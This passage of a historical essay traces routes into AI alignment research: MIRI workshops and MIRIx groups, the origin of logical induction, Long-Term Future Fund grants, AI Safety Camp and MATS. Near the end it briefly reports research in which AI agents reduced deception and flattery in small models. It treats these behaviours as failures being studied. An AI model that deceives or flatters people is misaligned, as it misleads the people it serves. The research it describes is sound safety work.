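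Nate Soares joined the staff at the same time. He was a software engineer at Google in Seattle, and had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for its December 2013 workshop. MIRI was impressed by his writing as well as his mathematics, and invited him to become an associate. He expected to keep his job at Google and give part of his salary to MIRI, and thought that if MIRI could ever afford more full-time researchers, he shouldn't be its first choice. About three months later he became a full-time researcher there. In roughly his first year he wrote or co-wrote twelve papers, nine of them as main author, and compiled MIRI's technical agenda and its guide for new researchers. He became executive director in June 2015.

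A workshop was a better test of potential researchers than a visiting fellowship. It took a week rather than a month or more, so people could come without leaving their jobs. Staff could watch them work on a real problem and invite the best back. Soares also eased the old shortage of people to write papers. But recruiting through workshops favoured people who could teach themselves advanced mathematics in their spare time and already found MIRI's problems interesting.

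When Soares took over, the research team had only three people, with a fourth, Jessica Taylor, due in August. He said MIRI was short of talent rather than money, and planned four or five more workshops that summer. A questioner on the EA Forum suggested that the turn to mathematics had left volunteers and supporters with less to do. Soares disagreed about supporters, but he discussed only donors. He named four people who gave generously out of their earnings, and said ten like them would match the Thiel Foundation's annual support. One of the four was Ethan Dickinson, and in its December 2012 newsletter the institute had thanked a volunteer of that name for transcribing Summit talks.

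### MIRIx and the origin of logical induction

In 2014 MIRI started a program called MIRIx, which paid the expenses of groups that met elsewhere. MIRI said it wanted to get more people thinking about AI safety, find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and find people to hire. A meeting could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. Sometimes a MIRI researcher came to the first meeting or joined by video to give tutorials.

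MIRI eventually listed 15 groups, from Los Angeles and Vancouver to Zagreb, Tel Aviv and Kagoshima in Japan. Their contacts included Tom Everitt in Canberra, Alex Mennen in Los Angeles and Vanessa Kosoy in Tel Aviv, who all won money in the AI Alignment Prize. The groups may have helped them win, or they may have been the kind of people who both start groups and win prizes.

The Los Angeles group has the best claim to a result. Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a mathematics doctorate there, tells the story in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In December 2013 he described an idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at the local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same question, how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to settle. They started the first MIRIx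 group in April 2014. Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop.

They soon gave up on his idea. After a visit to MIRI that August, Garrabrant set the group a new problem, the Benford test. It is named after a law about the first digits of numbers. In many long lists of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The powers of 3 follow this law.

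*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies Benford's law to a sequence of numbers, most of them far too large to compute. The first two are 3³, or 27, and 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit, but because it is a power of 3, a sensible estimate is that it has about a 30% chance of beginning with 1. A program with limited time passes the test if its estimates of this chance for later numbers in the sequence approach log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%.

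A programmer could cheat by typing in that figure, so there is also a general version. Suppose a program can quickly recognise a certain class of statements, a fraction p of them are true, and no quick calculation can pick out a subgroup where that fraction differs. The program's probabilities for statements in any such class must then approach p. The paper's solution looks for a simple class that contains a given statement, checks the class for unusual subgroups, and uses the share of its members proved true so far as the statement's probability.

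The group worked on the problem for about six months without success. In March 2015 Garrabrant found a method that he considered ugly, and asked Muehlhauser for a summer job so he could write it up. He became a contractor instead, and a full-time employee that December. The resulting paper has seven authors, two of whom listed no institution.

The method had a serious gap. Its probability for a single statement might never settle down, however long the program ran. Garrabrant wanted probabilities that passed the Benford test and also ended up obeying the ordinary laws of probability. He found the connection in February 2016, while walking to work. Think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true:

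- If tickets for "the first digit is 1" always cost 50 cents, a gambler can keep selling them at a profit, because only about 30% pay out.
- If a ticket for a statement costs 40 cents and a ticket for its opposite costs 50 cents, a gambler can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting $1.

A gambler could make money from either fault. Garrabrant required that no gambler could win an unlimited amount by starting with limited money, seeing the prices every day and betting whenever they liked. The same day, he and Taylor showed that such prices exist if the gamblers' bets change smoothly as prices change, and that these gamblers are enough to enforce both requirements. This result, logical induction, persuaded Open Philanthropy to make its much larger grant to MIRI in 2017.

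A local group produced the test, and a paid researcher found the theory that passed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) acknowledges the Los Angeles group, another MIRIx group that met on Discord, and attendees of MIRI's summer fellows programme. The Los Angeles group also helped MIRI recruit, as MIRI had hoped, since Demski later joined the staff too. Its success depended partly on luck, because Garrabrant and Demski happened to go to the same meetup.

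MIRI discontinued MIRIx in 2024. By then newcomers had several other ways in.

### Grants to independent researchers

After the AI Alignment Prize ended in January 2019, Vladimir Slepnev thought beginners needed steady support and mentoring more than another contest. Two months later the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund started in 2017, paid out $875,150 to 21 recipients. Most were individuals, and many received about $30,000, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019).

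Alexander Turner, who had won money in two rounds of the prize, was paying for his doctorate by teaching. The fund gave him $30,000 to spend more time on alignment. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grant, thought Turner's work on side effects was very unlikely to make much progress on the main problems, but he relied on researchers he trusted who were more enthusiastic. He admired Turner for reading mathematics textbooks and reviewing them on LessWrong, starting on open problems before he had finished studying, and asking for criticism early.

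Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, David Girardo, Nikhil Kunapuli and Anand Srinivasan. Kunapuli's grant paid him to study how living things survive mutations and how ecosystems adjust to them, an unusual way to learn about safe exploration by AI systems. Zhu's reasons included how much he learned from talking to each of the three, and he disclosed that he had founded a company with Srinivasan. MIRI's researchers were going to assess the work, but a stranger with an equally good idea would have found it harder to get the money.

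The fund grew quickly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It approved about 37% of all applications, and half of those it didn't reject immediately.

In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to close it. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The outgoing head gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had moved into AI safety, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals were also legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund, and he had been avoiding some of the unusual grants he liked most. He added that grantmakers seldom know a subject deeply enough to back a promising idea that other people overlook or look down on.

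A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened immediately. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, anyone can apply, and most grants will be below $150,000. Individuals are still eligible, but the fund's managers think the field has plenty of ways to train people and too few new organisations to employ them.

### AI Safety Camp and MATS

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is the closest thing to the old unpaid work. The organisers pay stipends only when donors give enough. Project leaders need some research experience, but team members can be new to the subject. The ninth edition had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The eleventh ran online from January to April 2026. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects, on which participants were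 to work ten hours a week.

The best evidence on whether the camp works comes from *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), which followed 101 people from three online editions. Twenty-one had published nothing before the camp and later published on AI, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those who already had research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

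The estimate is plausible but rough. Nobody knows what the eight would have done without the camp, and the camp commissioned the study from a company whose two directors were former participants. Holton, who did the analysis, was not one of them, and said he had expected to find that the camp had changed hardly anyone's career.

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is much more selective. It pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time, and from 2026 it runs three times a year. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

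| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one mentor's group ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models did the early screening and scoring, a job that Anna Salamon had done herself for the visiting fellows.

With more than 17 applicants for each place, MATS has almost certainly turned away people who would have done well. In its review of several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Applicants who did well on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but their mentors didn't rate them any higher. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so the test may still identify weak applicants.

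MATS reports that three quarters of its pre-2026 participants now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, though people who can pass its selection process would often have found a job in the field anyway. In a 2025 survey, former fellows most often named better research skills (32 people) and a stronger résumé (30) as benefits. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful fellows were more likely to reply.

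AI companies also train newcomers. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, a list of events and fellowships, describes a four-month paid programme at Anthropic that began in July 2026, with mentors from the company. Some people use several routes in turn. One man left his job, spent four months studying and working on a camp project, attended MATS, and then lived on grants as an independent researcher.

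### What newcomers gained

The offer to a beginner has improved enormously since the Singularity Institute's house in Santa Clara:

| Route | Time | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting fellow, from 2009 | One to three months | Room, board and sometimes airfare |
| MIRIx group, 2014–2024 | Whatever the group chose | Expenses |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | Three months, ten hours a week | A stipend only if donations allow |
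| MATS, autumn 2026 | Ten weeks, full time | $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel, and $8,000 a month for computing |
| Anthropic's programme, July 2026 | Four months, full time | Pay, and about $15,000 a month for computing |

The autumn figures come from *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The money for computing matters because most alignment research now consists of experiments on trained models. Wei Dai and Slepnev needed only time and something to write on, but retraining a large model repeatedly requires a budget, and few hobbyists could pay $8,000 a month. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen proposed up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

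Pay after training has risen too, so parents and people with debts can now consider this work. Salamon earned about $36,000 at the Singularity Institute in 2011. Holton and Yagudin put salaries in 2024 at about $60,000 for a junior independent researcher and $200,000 to $300,000, not counting shares, at some private organisations.

Mentors save beginners from repeating old mistakes, as Slepnev had tried to do by commenting on prize entries individually, but they are scarce. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a defender of the camp pointed out that the camp was designed to work without established mentors for this reason, and said that MATS could not have replaced it for him.

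### What critics think the field lost

Some of the strongest criticism comes from the camp's own organisers. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, they list a job at OpenAI among former participants' successes, but say they consider such positions harmful on balance and are seriously concerned about jobs at other companies building general AI. They support projects that aim to slow AI development. MATS, by contrast, advertises mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as from non-profits. A fellow may be reluctant to ask whether a mentor's employer should be building its products at all. Dai and Hibbard had no such ties when they attacked the Singularity Institute's strategy, though some of the unpaid visiting fellows still deferred to Yudkowsky.

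Open posting has suffered for a different reason, the worry that published research could help other people build dangerous AI. In the June 2015 discussion, Dai asked Soares how he knew that MIRI's research wouldn't do this. Soares conceded that a good theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical statements would probably bring advanced AI sooner, but he thought ten years with solid foundations were better than twenty without them. Garrabrant found such a theory the next year, and he and his colleagues were unsure for much of the following six months whether to publish it, though they eventually did. Slepnev had posted his theorem while it was still rough and let strangers look for mistakes. An organisation that discusses the risks before publishing may avoid some harm, but it loses those early readers.

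The evidence that paid routes exclude unusual questions is mixed. In the summer 2026 round of MATS, 36 of the 687 people who applied to work on theory got offers. That is 5.2%, slightly below the 6.4% for experimental work, although some people applied for both. MATS says it looks for people whom other programmes might miss. But its own analysis found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than other references did, so people who already know the field have an advantage. The fund's outgoing managers couldn't always make the unusual grants they wanted to, but Turner's grant shows that a funder will sometimes pay for work he doubts.

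### Volunteers and amateurs in 2025 and 2026

Volunteers still do a good deal of work that supports research. The best-known example is AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI safety. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI, led the volunteer team that created it, and readers can suggest improvements to each article. The Long-Term Future Fund had given Miles $39,000 for his videos in 2019, so the leader of this volunteer project is a professional. Volunteers can also help with testing, publicity and programming for AISafety.com, a separate site that collects resources for people in the field.

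As in Muehlhauser's day, it is much easier to propose a volunteer project than to keep one going. AISafety.com also keeps a list called *Volunteer projects*. In March 2026 it had 38 entries, of which 18 were active, 4 were paused and 16 were looking for someone to run them. Even among the active projects, a dataset of alignment writing needed a maintainer and a chatbot project needed a new developer.

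Most of the projects are directories, translations, news feeds and ways for people to meet. One is a guide to living frugally, intended to make people less dependent on a day job. Very few involve original research. One exception is AI-Plans, which collects proposals for aligning AI and holds events where volunteers look for flaws in them.

Amateurs who want to do research can still join an AI Safety Camp team. In early 2025, one team of 23 people studied neural networks that predict the next number in a series or infer the equation behind it. They expected these networks to be easier to understand than language models because the task is precisely defined. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes their results as intermediate. A small, precise question like this suits people with ten hours a week and little computing power.

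This kind of work also suits AI agents. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents working as researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

AI agents could make it harder for beginners to get noticed. A neat experiment with a clear score used to be good evidence that someone could do research, but a mentor may now wonder how much of it an agent did. But amateurs can use agents too. Someone with a full-time job could set up an experiment in the evening and read the results the next day, if they could afford the computing.

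AI agents do best when someone has already defined success, and defining it was often the hobbyists' most useful contribution. Vladimir Nesov's puzzle about the coin toss gave Dai a definite problem to solve. Garrabrant had to invent the Benford test before anyone could look for a program that passed it. The Los Angeles group then spent six months searching for one, work that an AI agent could now take over.
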